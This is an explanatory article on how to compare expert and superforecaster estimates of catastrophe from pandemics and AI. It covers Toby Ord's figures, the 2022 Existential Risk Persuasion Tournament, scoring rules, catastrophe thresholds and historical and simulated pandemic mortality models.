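# Expert disagreement about pandemic and AI catastrophe, and how to compare the estimates

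## What the numbers measure and who gives them

An estimate of catastrophic risk is a person's probability that an event will kill a large share of humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Such events are rare or have never happened, so researchers cannot rely on counting past cases. Instead, they ask specialists in a particular risk and generalists who have forecast well on other subjects. On pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI), the answers differ by factors of ten, a hundred and sometimes more.

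Experts often refer to *The Precipice* (2020), in which the philosopher Toby Ord gave a personal estimate for each major threat over the next hundred years. *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020) discusses Ord's estimates of 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics (caused by deliberately genetically altered pathogens) and 1 in 10 for AI that escapes human control ("unaligned AI" in the book). Ord has since commented on the estimates without giving new numbers. In the February 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord said that none had moved far and that the news on pandemics and AI was mixed, with no clear direction. In the November 2025 interview *Will AI Destroy Humanity?*, Ord called the case for AI risk "certainly less speculative now".

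In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 people forecast long-run threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. In *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, Williams compares Ord's 3.3% for pandemics with a much lower estimate, the median of 0.012% (about 1 in 8,000) from the tournament's superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate prediction.

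Ord warned readers against false precision. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a 2020 forum essay, quotes the caption to his table, which says that each figure "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". The essay finds even that range surprisingly confident and suggests that the figures might be uncertain by whole orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Ord's caveat does not close the gap with the superforecasters, since a third of his pandemic figure is still about 90 times theirs.

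### Probability for an event that can happen only once

A probability of extinction is a degree of belief, meaning how confident a person is that extinction will happen, on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). Someone who gives a 10% probability of extinction from AI is about as confident that it will happen as they would be of drawing the only black ball from an urn of ten balls. An insurer who gives a driver a 5% chance of an accident is instead reporting how often similar drivers have accidents, and extinction has no such frequency.

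Some degrees of belief are better supported than others. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) distinguish estimates based on past cases, on a theory of how the event comes about, and on judgement alone. Estimates of asteroid risk are well supported because astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate to large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI catastrophe has neither comparable past events nor a theory, so the figures are guesses and governments should not base policy on them. Pandemic estimates fall somewhere in between, because historians can list centuries of plagues but no engineered pathogen has yet killed people on that scale.

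A guess can still be tested if the question resolves, meaning that a date arrives on which everyone can see what happened. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who helped to run the XPT, made this the basis of forecasting research. As Harford recounts in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), Tetlock replaced vague prophecy with predictions tied to an objective measure and a deadline. A scoring rule turns the result into a number. The simplest, the Brier score, gives a penalty of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the event happens, a forecaster who said 80% gets a penalty of 0.04, and one who said 30% gets 0.49. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. It penalizes confident errors much more heavily, and a forecaster who gave 0% to an event that happens gets an infinite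 penalty.

Both rules are *proper*, meaning that forecasters expect their best score when they report exactly what they believe. To prove this for the Brier score, suppose someone believes an event has probability p but reports q. Their expected penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which equals (q − p)² + p(1 − p) and is smallest when q = p.

None of this helps much with extinction, because nobody would be left to score the forecasts if it happened, and survivors would learn very little about which forecast was better if it didn't. *The Extinction Tournament* (Alexander, 2023) makes this point about survival with two of the XPT's figures for AI extinction by 2100, 3% from experts and 0.4% from superforecasters. Suppose an observer in 2022 thought the two forecasts equally likely to be right. The probability of survival to 2100 is 97% under the experts' forecast and 99.6% under the superforecasters',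 so if humanity survives, the observer should then give the superforecasters a 50.7% chance of having been right and the experts 49.3%.

A good record on everyday questions also doesn't show that a forecaster handles very small probabilities well. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and a rival who is just as good but never gives a probability below 1%. The rival overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. They calculate that it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts for the Brier score to reliably show the difference. That number is inflated because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, something like a hundred thousand would be enough, which is still far more than the 59 in the XPT.

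Forecasters may also give high-looking numbers without being biased. Someone who thinks the true probability is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million should report the average, about 0.5%. That is half the higher figure but about 5,000 times the lower one, so in ratio terms it is close to the top of the range.

Such an estimate can only be judged indirectly. One way is to check the same people's accuracy on nearer questions, which helps only if their skill carries over to distant ones. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* does this for 38 XPT questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Another is to study smaller disasters, which Harford thinks might well be informative about larger ones. The XPT's organisers also used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting other forecasters' answers. This gives people a reason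 to work hard on a question that will never resolve, though a group with a shared mistake can score well. Estimates can also be checked for contradictions, since nobody can coherently give extinction a higher probability than an event that extinction would include.

### What counts as a catastrophe

That last check works only if the questions are exact, and Ord and the superforecasters answered different questions. Published estimates use at least five thresholds.

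| Threshold | Scale, with 8 billion people alive | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100,000 deaths | about 0.001% of humanity | 2025 survey on AI and biological attack |
| More than 1% of humanity within five years | 80 million deaths | XPT |
| More than 10% of humanity within five years | 800 million deaths | XPT and later surveys |
| Fewer than 5,000 survivors | nearly everyone | XPT |
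| Existential catastrophe | no fixed number of deaths | *The Precipice* |

Below, "catastrophe" means the 10% threshold unless stated otherwise, and "extinction" in the forecasting studies means fewer than 5,000 survivors. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* uses the 100,000-death threshold. It studies whether large language models, the technology behind chatbots, make epidemics more likely, and it covers only epidemics that people cause. Ord uses "existential catastrophe" to mean the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a permanent dystopia.

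The lower thresholds are far apart. Ord estimates that Covid killed more than 25 million people, roughly 0.3% of humanity. That is more than 250 times the 100,000-death threshold, but only about a third of the 1% threshold. Alexander says the Black Death killed about a fifth of the world's people, but over a few decades, so it is unclear whether it would count as a catastrophe under the five-year window.

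The probabilities change just as sharply with the death toll. The median superforecaster in the XPT gave a 3.63% chance that a natural pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity by 2100, a 1% chance that one would kill more than 10%, and a 0.0018% chance that one would cause extinction. The same group made all three forecasts about the same hazard, but the first probability is about 2,000 times the last, and either could be reported as "the risk of a pandemic".

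The wider definition explains only a small part of why Ord's figure is so much higher, and the disagreement is mostly real. The superforecasters gave an engineered pathogen a 0.8% chance of killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. That is well below Ord's 1 in 30 (about 3.3%), even though his figure is for an outcome that ought to be far rarer.

AI estimates are also ambiguous about what counts as the cause. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* lists five things that "unaligned AI" might cover, including a system that pursues its own aims, an obedient system that makes a disastrous mistake, and an obedient system with a malicious owner. Ord mostly describes a system that seizes control, and the essay's author could not tell whether his 1 in 10 included the other cases. Public statements tend to be even less precise. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to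 AI's Most Important Questions*, gives about a 50% chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI, in a sentence that gives no date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) compares a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades, which it attributes to Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, with an expert figure of 2% for an AI catastrophe by 2050. These are different events, because a catastrophe requires the death of only a tenth of humanity. Anyone who gives extinction a 25% chance must give catastrophe at least the same chance, so on equal terms the two views are, if anything, further apart than these figures suggest.

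### From one year to a century

Dates cause as much confusion as thresholds, because some studies ask about a single year and others about the whole century. If an event has probability p in any one year, the chance of getting through that year without it is 1 − p. The chance of getting through n years is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one such event is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The XPT forecasters needed this formula for natural pandemics. Many of them began from a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past. They disagreed about which centuries and which plagues to count, and Williams reports base rates from 0.1% to 0.5% a year for a pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity, most often 0.3% to 0.35%. At 0.3% a year, the probability over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100 is 1 − 0.997⁷⁸, or about 21%. (Multiplying 0.3% by 78 gives 23%. This shortcut is accurate enough for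 small totals but not for large ones, where it can exceed 100%.) The same formula converts the superforecasters' 3.63% by 2100 to 0.047% a year, about a sixth of the usual base rate. Most forecasters justified going below the base rate by pointing to modern medicine.

Ord and the XPT also differ in time horizon. Ord's 1 in 30 (3.3%) covers 100 years. If the risk is constant over time, the formula converts this to 2.6% over the XPT's 78 years, so the longer horizon explains almost none of the gap.

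Readers need to know an annual figure's death threshold to interpret it. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the full paper on the 2025 survey, reports a median expert estimate of 0.3% a year for a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The plague base rate is also 0.3% a year, but for a death toll 800 times larger.

All of this assumes that every year carries the same risk and that what happens in one year doesn't affect the next. That is tolerable for natural plagues, though vaccines and air travel have changed the odds since the Middle Ages. It is a poor assumption for engineered pathogens and AI, because the danger depends on technology that is changing quickly. This dependence shows in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute has repeated since 2025 with AI experts, superforecasters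 and members of the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that in the May and June 2026 wave, the median expert gave an AI catastrophe by 2100 a probability of 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

With that kind of uncertainty, the risks in different years are not independent. If there is a 10% chance that AI carries a 3% risk of catastrophe every year, and a 90% chance that it carries none, the risk in the first year is 0.3%, the same as with the plagues. Over 78 years, the total is about 9%, compared with 21% if the years were independent, because each year without a catastrophe is evidence that AI carries no risk. Converting a one-year AI forecast with the standard formula can therefore overstate the century's risk by a factor of two or more. The same conversion can understate it if AI capabilities are still improving.

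### Superforecasters, domain experts and machines

Studies usually report a group's median, which is the middle answer when all the answers are ranked. One extreme answer has little effect on the median, but the median does not show how widely the answers vary. If five people answer 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%, their median is 1% and their mean is about 12%. Both are correct, but a reader who does not know which one a study used can be off by a factor of about twelve in a case like this.

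The superforecasters in the XPT had earned that label through their forecasting results, either in a 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues or as top performers in later tournaments run by the company Good Judgment Inc. The questions in those contests resolved quickly, and it is unknown whether the skill extends to forecasts as far ahead as 2100.

A domain expert is someone the organisers recruit for knowledge of a particular risk, and the level of expertise required varies. The XPT recruited its 80 experts through advertisements and by approaching university departments, research laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk. Fourteen counted as experts on biological risk, and eight of those were graduate students. Only seven answered the closing survey, which asked about catastrophe and extinction from pathogens, so the biorisk experts' median on those questions is the fourth-highest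 of seven answers. Williams warns against treating the group as representative, especially because the organisers sought people with an interest in existential risk. On the AI side, Alexander quotes Peter McCluskey, a participating superforecaster who was unusually worried about AI, as saying he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he met only a small fraction of the participants.

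People in both groups, like people in general, have little practice in telling a 0.1% chance from a 0.01% chance, so recruiting different participants would not solve the problem. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, acknowledged that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and that the XPT's numbers could be too high or too low.

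Since September 2026, several leading AI models have also estimated catastrophic risks, on a Forecasting Research Institute dashboard called the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). The models search the web for evidence and make new estimates every week. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. Human extinction is far from an ordinary question, and Alexander thinks researchers now have to find out how quickly the AI advantage decays as questions become less ordinary.

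## How far apart the estimates are

The XPT is the best source for measuring the disagreement, because superforecasters and specialists answered the same questions about several risks. Before it, there was little to compare. Karger said in a podcast interview published by Rodriguez and Harris that a literature search had found individual authors' estimates, a few policy reports, and a survey that people at a conference had filled in quickly.

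### How the tournament worked

The XPT ran from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, and ended a month before ChatGPT's release. The organisers asked for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks and offered $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy, according to the recruitment notice *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*. All participants had to forecast the main risks, most of them for 2030, 2050 and 2100. They also answered a random selection from 45 questions about nearer events, such as the cost of the most expensive AI training run by 2024.

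In the first stage, participants forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's numbers. They then joined teams made up of either superforecasters or experts from all the fields, and could revise their forecasts after discussion. In the third stage, the organisers merged these into mixed teams, which debated the questions again. Finally, each team reviewed other teams' forecasts and made any last changes. Participants explained their forecasts throughout, and wrote more than five million words. Each team also summarised the best arguments for its median and for higher and lower figures.

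To reward persuasion, the organisers gave some of the prize money to forecasters whose comments and explanations were voted most useful by their teammates. For questions that would resolve soon, they set money aside to pay accurate forecasters in 2024 and 2030 under a proper scoring rule. That doesn't work for 2100, since few people will think harder today to earn $10 in 78 years, so they used reciprocal scoring for the distant questions.

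### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can check yet

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that divides people with strong forecasting records into two groups that cannot see each other's work. Each person predicts the median answer of the other group, and the closer the prediction, the larger the prize. The organisers can pay out as soon as the answers are in. A forecaster who expects the other group to be careful and well informed has to work out what such people will conclude, and the natural way to do that is to research the question.

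People could also match each other by all being lazy. Suppose the question is how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and Anna, Bob and Charlie win a prize only if they all give the same number. Each could write 0 without thinking, find 100 million with a quick search, or arrive at 500 million after serious modelling. If all three write 0, none of them gains by changing alone, so 0 is a stable answer, and so are the other two numbers. But suppose Bob and Charlie know that at least one of the three always does the work. They can win only by matching that person, so 500 million becomes the only stable answer. This holds even if they don't know who the hard worker is, but the prize must be worth the effort, and everyone must expect those who do the work to reach the same number. That last condition is doubtful for AI extinction, where the XPT's two groups debated for months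 and their estimates still differed by a factor of about eight.

Expectations about other people's mistakes matter too. Let T be a forecaster's best estimate of the truth and M their best estimate of the others' average answer. If they give weight α to being right and weight π to the prize, they choose the forecast f that minimises

α(f − T)² + π(f − M)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives f = (αT + πM)/(α + π), a weighted average of the two estimates. Someone who thinks the others are unbiased has M = T and reports T. Someone who expects the others to be too high by b reports T + πb/(α + π), so a bigger prize moves their answer further from their real opinion. Karger and colleagues reply that people with strong records are unlikely to be biased, which is reasonable for elections and oil prices but much less so for extinction.

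Private knowledge causes a similar problem, because a forecaster who has read an obscure article gains nothing by using it if the other team has missed it. A large team is less likely to miss it. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Friends on opposite teams could also agree on an answer in advance, which is a reason to keep the teams anonymous.

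In June 2021 the same researchers tested reciprocal scoring on 1,284 people recruited online, who answered ten questions about things like Covid cases, the weather and oil prices less than four weeks ahead. The researchers randomly split them into three groups. One group could win $100 prizes for the most accurate answers, another for the answers closest to those of a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and the third by lottery. On a standardised measure of error, where lower is better, the medians were −0.53 with accuracy prizes, −0.52 with reciprocal scoring and −0.34 with the lottery. On a second measure, which accounted for people's full range of uncertainty, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than accuracy prizes but still better than the lottery. The method therefore gets people to make an effort on questions with recent data to look up, but nobody has shown that it improves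 forecasts for 2100.

Participants in the XPT gave their own probabilities and separately predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. Only the predictions earned a reciprocal score. The institute publishes the medians of people's own probabilities, which participants had no financial reason to shade towards the crowd, but also no direct financial reason to get right.

### The medians for 2100

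The pathogen figures below come from Williams, and the AI figures come from Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute. The totals for any cause come from the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. "Relevant experts" means biorisk experts for pathogens, AI experts for AI, and experts from all fields for the totals.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Relevant experts | Experts' figure ÷ superforecasters' |
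|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, natural pathogen | 1% | 0.85% | 0.85 |
| Catastrophe, engineered pathogen | 0.8% | 3% | 3.8 |
| Catastrophe, AI | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| Catastrophe, any cause | 9% | 20% | 2.2 |
| Extinction, natural pathogen | 0.0018% | 0.01% | 5.6 |
| Extinction, engineered pathogen | about 0.01% | 1% | about 100 |
| Extinction, AI | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
| Extinction, any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |

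The experts gave the higher figure in every row but the first. A clear difference in forecasting skill doesn't explain this, since the Forecasting Research Institute later found the two groups about equally accurate on 38 shorter-term questions.

The totals come from separate questions and are not sums of the rows above them. The superforecasters' medians for extinction from pathogens, AI, nuclear war and natural disasters add up to about 0.47%, less than half their total of 1%. The figures may still be consistent, because medians for separate causes need not add up to the median for the total, and the superforecasters may have had other causes in mind.

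Which disagreement is largest depends on the measure. The groups' estimates of extinction from an engineered pathogen differ by a factor of 100, but by less than one percentage point. Their estimates of AI catastrophe differ by a factor of less than six, but by almost ten percentage points. Karger sees a use for both measures. Ratios matter in a cost-benefit calculation, where a probability 100 times higher makes the expected harm 100 times greater. Percentage points matter to someone who wants to keep a risk below a fixed level. If that level is 5%, the experts' figure for AI catastrophe is well above it and the superforecasters' is below it. The two disagreements are about the same size in expected deaths, at roughly 79 million each, assuming a population of eight billion and counting a catastrophe at its minimum of 800 million deaths.

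Dividing a group's extinction figure by its catastrophe figure gives a rough idea of how likely the group thinks a catastrophe is to kill nearly everyone. The result is rough because both figures are medians, and no single forecaster need hold both. For AI, it is 18% for superforecasters and 25% for experts, so almost all of their disagreement is about whether an AI catastrophe will happen at all. For engineered pathogens, it is about 1 in 80 for superforecasters and 1 in 3 for experts. The groups differ by a factor of just under 4 on the chance of such a catastrophe, and by a factor of about 27 on the chance that, if one happens, it leaves 5,000 or fewer survivors.

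### Agreement and the historical record

In *The Extinction Tournament*, Alexander suggests that the two groups gave similar answers where both could use clear past data, as on global warming and how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency. He says they disagreed about things that had never happened, such as a global nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI takeover. The catastrophe rows fit this pattern well. The groups' estimates nearly match on natural pathogens, which have a record going back centuries, but differ more on engineered pathogens and still more on AI.

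The extinction row for natural pathogens does not fit this pattern. The hazard and the historical record are the same as for natural-pathogen catastrophe, but the experts' figure is 5.6 times the superforecasters', the same ratio as for AI catastrophe. This is probably because no recorded plague came close to killing everyone. Forecasters can count past plagues to estimate the chance of a very bad one, but they then have to judge how quickly the probability falls as the death toll rises from a tenth of humanity to nearly all of it. The superforecasters' medians imply that about 1 in 560 natural-pathogen catastrophes would end in extinction, while the experts' imply about 1 in 85. So a historical record narrows the disagreement only if it includes events of about the size being forecast.

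Two other results support this version. In the XPT, both groups put the chance of extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroid impacts, at about 0.004%. The record of past asteroid impacts includes very large ones. There is no comparable record for extinction from nuclear war, and there the experts' median of 0.55% was more than seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%. The asteroid result also makes it less likely that the groups differ merely because they handle tiny probabilities differently, since experts who inflated every small number would have inflated that one too.

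However, a good historical record does not guarantee agreement. The experts' median probability that a natural pathogen will kill more than 1% of humanity was more than twice the superforecasters', even though such an event has more precedents than a full catastrophe. Forecasters can accept the same history and disagree about how much modern medicine has changed the odds. The near-match on natural catastrophe may also be partly luck, because it depends on a very small group of biorisk experts.

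### Worry about one risk and worry about the others

Participants who gave higher probabilities for AI also tended to give higher ones for pathogens and nuclear war, a correlation that the Forecasting Research Institute describes as high. Temperament is an obvious possible explanation, since pessimistic people could give higher numbers whatever the subject. Karger prefers to explain the pattern by beliefs about how fragile the world is. Someone who thinks that governments cooperate badly in a crisis, for example, has a reason to worry about all of these risks. Karger admits that the tournament cannot show whether the pattern comes from such beliefs or from general optimism and pessimism.

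The risks themselves may also be connected. If AI makes it easier to design a pathogen or destabilises relations between nuclear powers, a person who expects rapid progress in AI should raise all three estimates, and the correlation would reflect consistent reasoning. The correlation could also arise because people read the same work and know each other. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which existential risk is a central concern.

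General pessimism cannot explain all the differences in the table, because it would raise the experts' figures by a similar factor for every risk, and the ratios run from slightly below 1 to about 100. The biorisk experts were also less pessimistic than the superforecasters on some biological questions. Williams reports that they expected 0.5 laboratory escapes with more than 1,000 deaths by 2050, against the superforecasters' 0.68. Their median forecast for biological attacks with more than 100,000 deaths by 2050 was zero, while the superforecasters expected about 0.15 such attacks by states and 0.04 by other groups. The experts' forecast of zero is hard to reconcile with their much higher figures for engineered catastrophe and extinction by 2100. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates to specific ways a disaster could happen, or that the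 experts had other routes in mind, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen.

Outlook also seems to matter much less for near events. The organisers found that the third of participants most worried about AI and the third least worried expected similar things over the next few years. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the people most convinced of the danger from AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when the result is unlikely to embarrass them. This could apply to sceptics as much as to worriers, and it would let a general outlook shape the forecasts that nobody can check.

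The most worried participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was about AI in the long run. This helps explain why the people who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of disaster, and makes that result weaker evidence for low estimates than it may seem. According to Hadshar, the median probability of extinction from AI was 0.088% among the 16 superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores, compared with 0.38% among all superforecasters. Among the five AI experts with the best scores, it was 0.24%, compared with 3% among all AI experts.

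These people may well be better judges, but anyone who assumes that others think roughly as they do will score badly if their own answer is far from the median, even if it is right. Superforecasters also outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with one another. The two groups predicted the experts about equally well.

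### Pandemic and AI questions under different conditions

Participants forecast the pathogen and AI risks in the table in different ways. The AI questions went through all four stages, with written reasons, team discussion and chances to revise. The questions on catastrophe and extinction from pathogens appeared only in two surveys, one before the tournament and one after, and participants gave numbers without reasons. The organisers and their funders were worried about information hazards, meaning knowledge that could help someone do harm. A team that spent weeks working out how a pathogen might kill a tenth of humanity could have produced a guide for an attacker. The teams did have long debates about pathogens that kill more than 1% of humanity, but not about pandemics at the scale where the groups disagree most.

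As a result, researchers have both groups' estimates of the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen, but no written record of why the biorisk experts thought it so much more likely than the superforecasters did. For AI, they can read the arguments on both sides and look for where they disagree.

A more serious weakness is that the experts' pathogen figures in the table come from only seven people. Even if those seven were a random sample of all biorisk experts, which they were not, a 95% confidence interval for the wider group's median would have to run from their lowest answer to their highest. An interval from the second-lowest to the second-highest would give only 87.5% confidence. For the 30 AI experts who forecast AI catastrophe, the equivalent 95% interval runs only from the 10th-lowest answer to the 21st-lowest. The hundredfold gap on engineered extinction, the most striking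 number in the table, therefore has some of the weakest support.

That gap also widened over four months, from roughly tenfold in June to roughly a hundredfold. Between the two surveys, the superforecasters' median for engineered extinction fell by about a factor of ten, while the experts' rose slightly. Both groups also cut their figures for natural extinction about tenfold. Williams found the same shifts among people who had answered both surveys, so they were not caused by the more worried participants leaving. Either these people changed their minds, or they were never sure of their estimates to within a factor of ten. Without written reasons, it is impossible to tell which.

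Dropouts still affect the comparison between the two risks. The AI medians in the table include people who never answered the final survey. For those who did, Hadshar gives lower AI extinction medians of 0.225% for 78 superforecasters and 2% for 21 AI experts. The gap between the groups hardly changes, going from a factor of 7.9 to 8.9. But the superforecasters' figure for AI extinction falls from about 32 times their combined figure for pathogens to about 19 times, only because the people behind the two figures now overlap more.

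The AI questions had to share the four months with other questions. McCluskey, the AI-concerned superforecaster whom Alexander quotes, thought the persuasion was "spread too thinly over 59 questions" and would have preferred to concentrate on a few central disagreements. Another participant, commenting on the institute's announcement, recalled that feedback from teammates often took more than a week, by which time the participant had forgotten their own reasoning. Even so, an AI expert who gave 12% had probably had to defend it to someone, while a biorisk expert who gave 3% had not.

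The wording of a question may affect estimates even more than the amount of debate does. Alongside the tournament, the organisers surveyed several hundred members of the public, whose median estimate for AI extinction by 2100 was 2%, between the superforecasters' and the experts'. The organisers then asked the same people again, this time showing them a list of known small probabilities, such as the chance of dying by lightning. The median fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million. When the organisers later removed the smallest examples from the list, they found that several people were choosing the lowest number shown and may have meant only that extinction was "very unlikely".

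By September 2024 the organisers had not tried this on superforecasters or experts. An institute employee, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on both groups, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. If the wording affects the two groups differently, it accounts for part of the gap between their XPT estimates.

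## How pandemic probabilities are estimated

Researchers can estimate the probability of natural pandemics by counting the epidemics in historical records or by simulating new ones on a computer. Neither method depends on how a survey question is worded. Both produce an exceedance probability, the chance that an event of at least a given size happens in a year. For a pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity, both give much higher probabilities than the XPT's forecasters did.

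### Counting past epidemics

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, separated how often epidemics start from how severe they become. They collected data on 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945. They measured severity as intensity, which is deaths per year divided by the world population when the epidemic began. They put the 1918 to 1920 influenza pandemic at 32 million deaths (estimates range from 20 to 100 million), which gives an intensity of 5.7 deaths per thousand people per year.

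They then fitted a curve called a generalized Pareto distribution to the intensities. It gives the probability H that an epidemic, once started, reaches an intensity of at least i deaths per thousand people a year:

H(i) = 0.38 × (1 + 1.40 × (i − 0.001) / 0.0113)^(−1/1.40).

The 0.38 is the share of epidemics above a low cut-off of 0.001, which today would be about 8,000 deaths a year. For severe epidemics, H is roughly proportional to i^(−0.71), so one ten times as intense is about a fifth as likely. This is a power law with a tail exponent of −0.71. At the intensity of the 1918 influenza, H is about 0.35%, or one epidemic in 285.

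The annual probability also depends on how many epidemics start. If n start in a year, the chance that none of them reaches intensity i is (1 − H(i))ⁿ. Marani and colleagues averaged this chance over 20-year periods because the number of recorded outbreaks varied widely over the centuries. For the period around 1918, they estimate a 1.1% annual chance of an epidemic at least as intense as the 1918 influenza, or one every 91 years on average. Using the outbreaks recorded from 2000 to 2019, they estimate 0.25%, or one every 400 years.

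The fall from 1.1% to 0.25% comes entirely from a lower count of outbreaks, because the severity curve stays the same. Marani and colleagues left out epidemics that vaccines or treatments had ended, so they used no severity data from after 1945. The 400-year figure therefore combines the outbreak rate of the 2000s with the severity of epidemics before modern drugs. Its 95% confidence interval, 332 to 489 years, is too narrow because it allows for errors of up to 50% in each recorded intensity but not for the chance that the three and a half centuries studied were unusually lucky or unlucky.

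Their most prominent result is a 38% chance of experiencing a pandemic "similar to COVID-19" in a 100-year lifetime. That figure is for a pandemic about eight times as deadly as Covid had been by 2021, to allow for what might have happened without lockdowns and contact tracing. For a pandemic of Covid's actual intensity, they estimate an average interval of 59 years, which implies a chance of about 82% over the same lifetime.

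### Simulating next year 100,000 times

Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues (2023), in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, argue that the historical record is too short and patchy to estimate the probability of rare events, so they use a method that insurers apply to earthquakes and floods. They assign a range of plausible values to each uncertain quantity, such as how easily a virus spreads. A computer model then draws a value for each, simulates an outbreak, and tracks infections around the world until transmission stops. The model accounts for travel, vaccines, the quality of local health systems and government countermeasures.

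Millions of such outbreaks make up a catalogue of 100,000 simulated years. Each one is a version of next year, so the exceedance probability is simply the share of them in which a large enough pandemic starts. Madhav and colleagues have since published the study as a chapter of *Disease Control Priorities*, a reference work on health spending, with the same headline estimates. The chapter gives these figures for influenza and coronaviruses:

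| Deaths in one pandemic | Chance per year | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 million | 6.3% | 16 years |
| More than 10 million | 4.2% | 24 years |
| More than 25 million | 2.6% | 38 years |
| More than 80 million (1% of humanity) | 0.8% | 120 years |
| More than 100 million | 0.6% | 170 years |
| About 220 million or more | 0.1% | 1,000 years |

The chapter estimates a 2–3% annual chance of a pandemic at least as deadly as Covid, and cites 6.5 million reported Covid deaths. In the table, however, an annual chance of 2–3% corresponds to roughly 20 to 35 million deaths, and the chance for 6.5 million deaths is more than 4.5%. The simulation also counts unreported deaths, so the 2–3% figure makes sense only with a much higher estimate of Covid's true toll.

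The published confidence intervals again cover only part of the uncertainty. For the one-in-1,000-year pandemic, the range is 190 to 300 million deaths. Madhav and colleagues calculated it by drawing smaller samples from the same catalogue, so an error in the model would affect every sample equally. They acknowledge that the model is least reliable for the largest pandemics, when governments might impose mass quarantine or society might collapse. Most of the authors have worked for the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, and outsiders cannot check much of the analysis because much of the code and data is proprietary.

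### Why the worst cases dominate the average

The simulation gives an average of 2.5 million deaths a year from respiratory pandemics, but in nine simulated years out of ten, no outbreak kills more than about 1,400 people. Pandemics with more than 50 million deaths make up 1.4% of the simulated events and cause 68% of the deaths. The smallest half of the outbreaks together cause 0.003% of the deaths.

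A power law shows why this happens. Suppose that epidemics ten times as large are a fifth as likely, as with an exponent of −0.71. Epidemics that kill between 10 and 100 million people then add about twice as much to the average death toll as those that kill between 1 and 10 million, because they are a fifth as likely but kill ten times as many people. The next band up adds about twice as much again. With any exponent between 0 and −1, the contributions keep growing, so the average is infinite unless something limits the size of an epidemic. With an exponent of −2, each band would add a tenth as much as the one below it, and smaller epidemics would account for most of the deaths.

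Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, say that pandemic death tolls follow a power law. They examined 72 epidemics that each killed at least 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to the first months of Covid. The median death toll was 76,000 and the mean was 4.9 million. The Black Death, which killed an estimated 137.5 million people, accounts for about 39% of all the deaths. If the true mean were finite, the largest epidemic's share of total deaths should shrink towards zero as more epidemics are added, and Cirillo and Taleb see no sign of that.

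They estimate a tail exponent of about −0.62, which implies an infinite average. No disease can kill more people than there are, so they stretch the scale before fitting the curve. A death toll y becomes

z = L − H ln((H − y)/(H − L)),

where L is the smallest toll that counts and H is the world population, 7.7 billion. For every epidemic so far, z is almost the same as y, but it goes to infinity as y approaches H. They fit the power law to z and convert the result back into deaths. For epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths, this gives an average of 20.1 million, compared with 13.9 million in the historical data. In their view, a plain average of past epidemics understates the danger because the worst possible ones have not happened yet.

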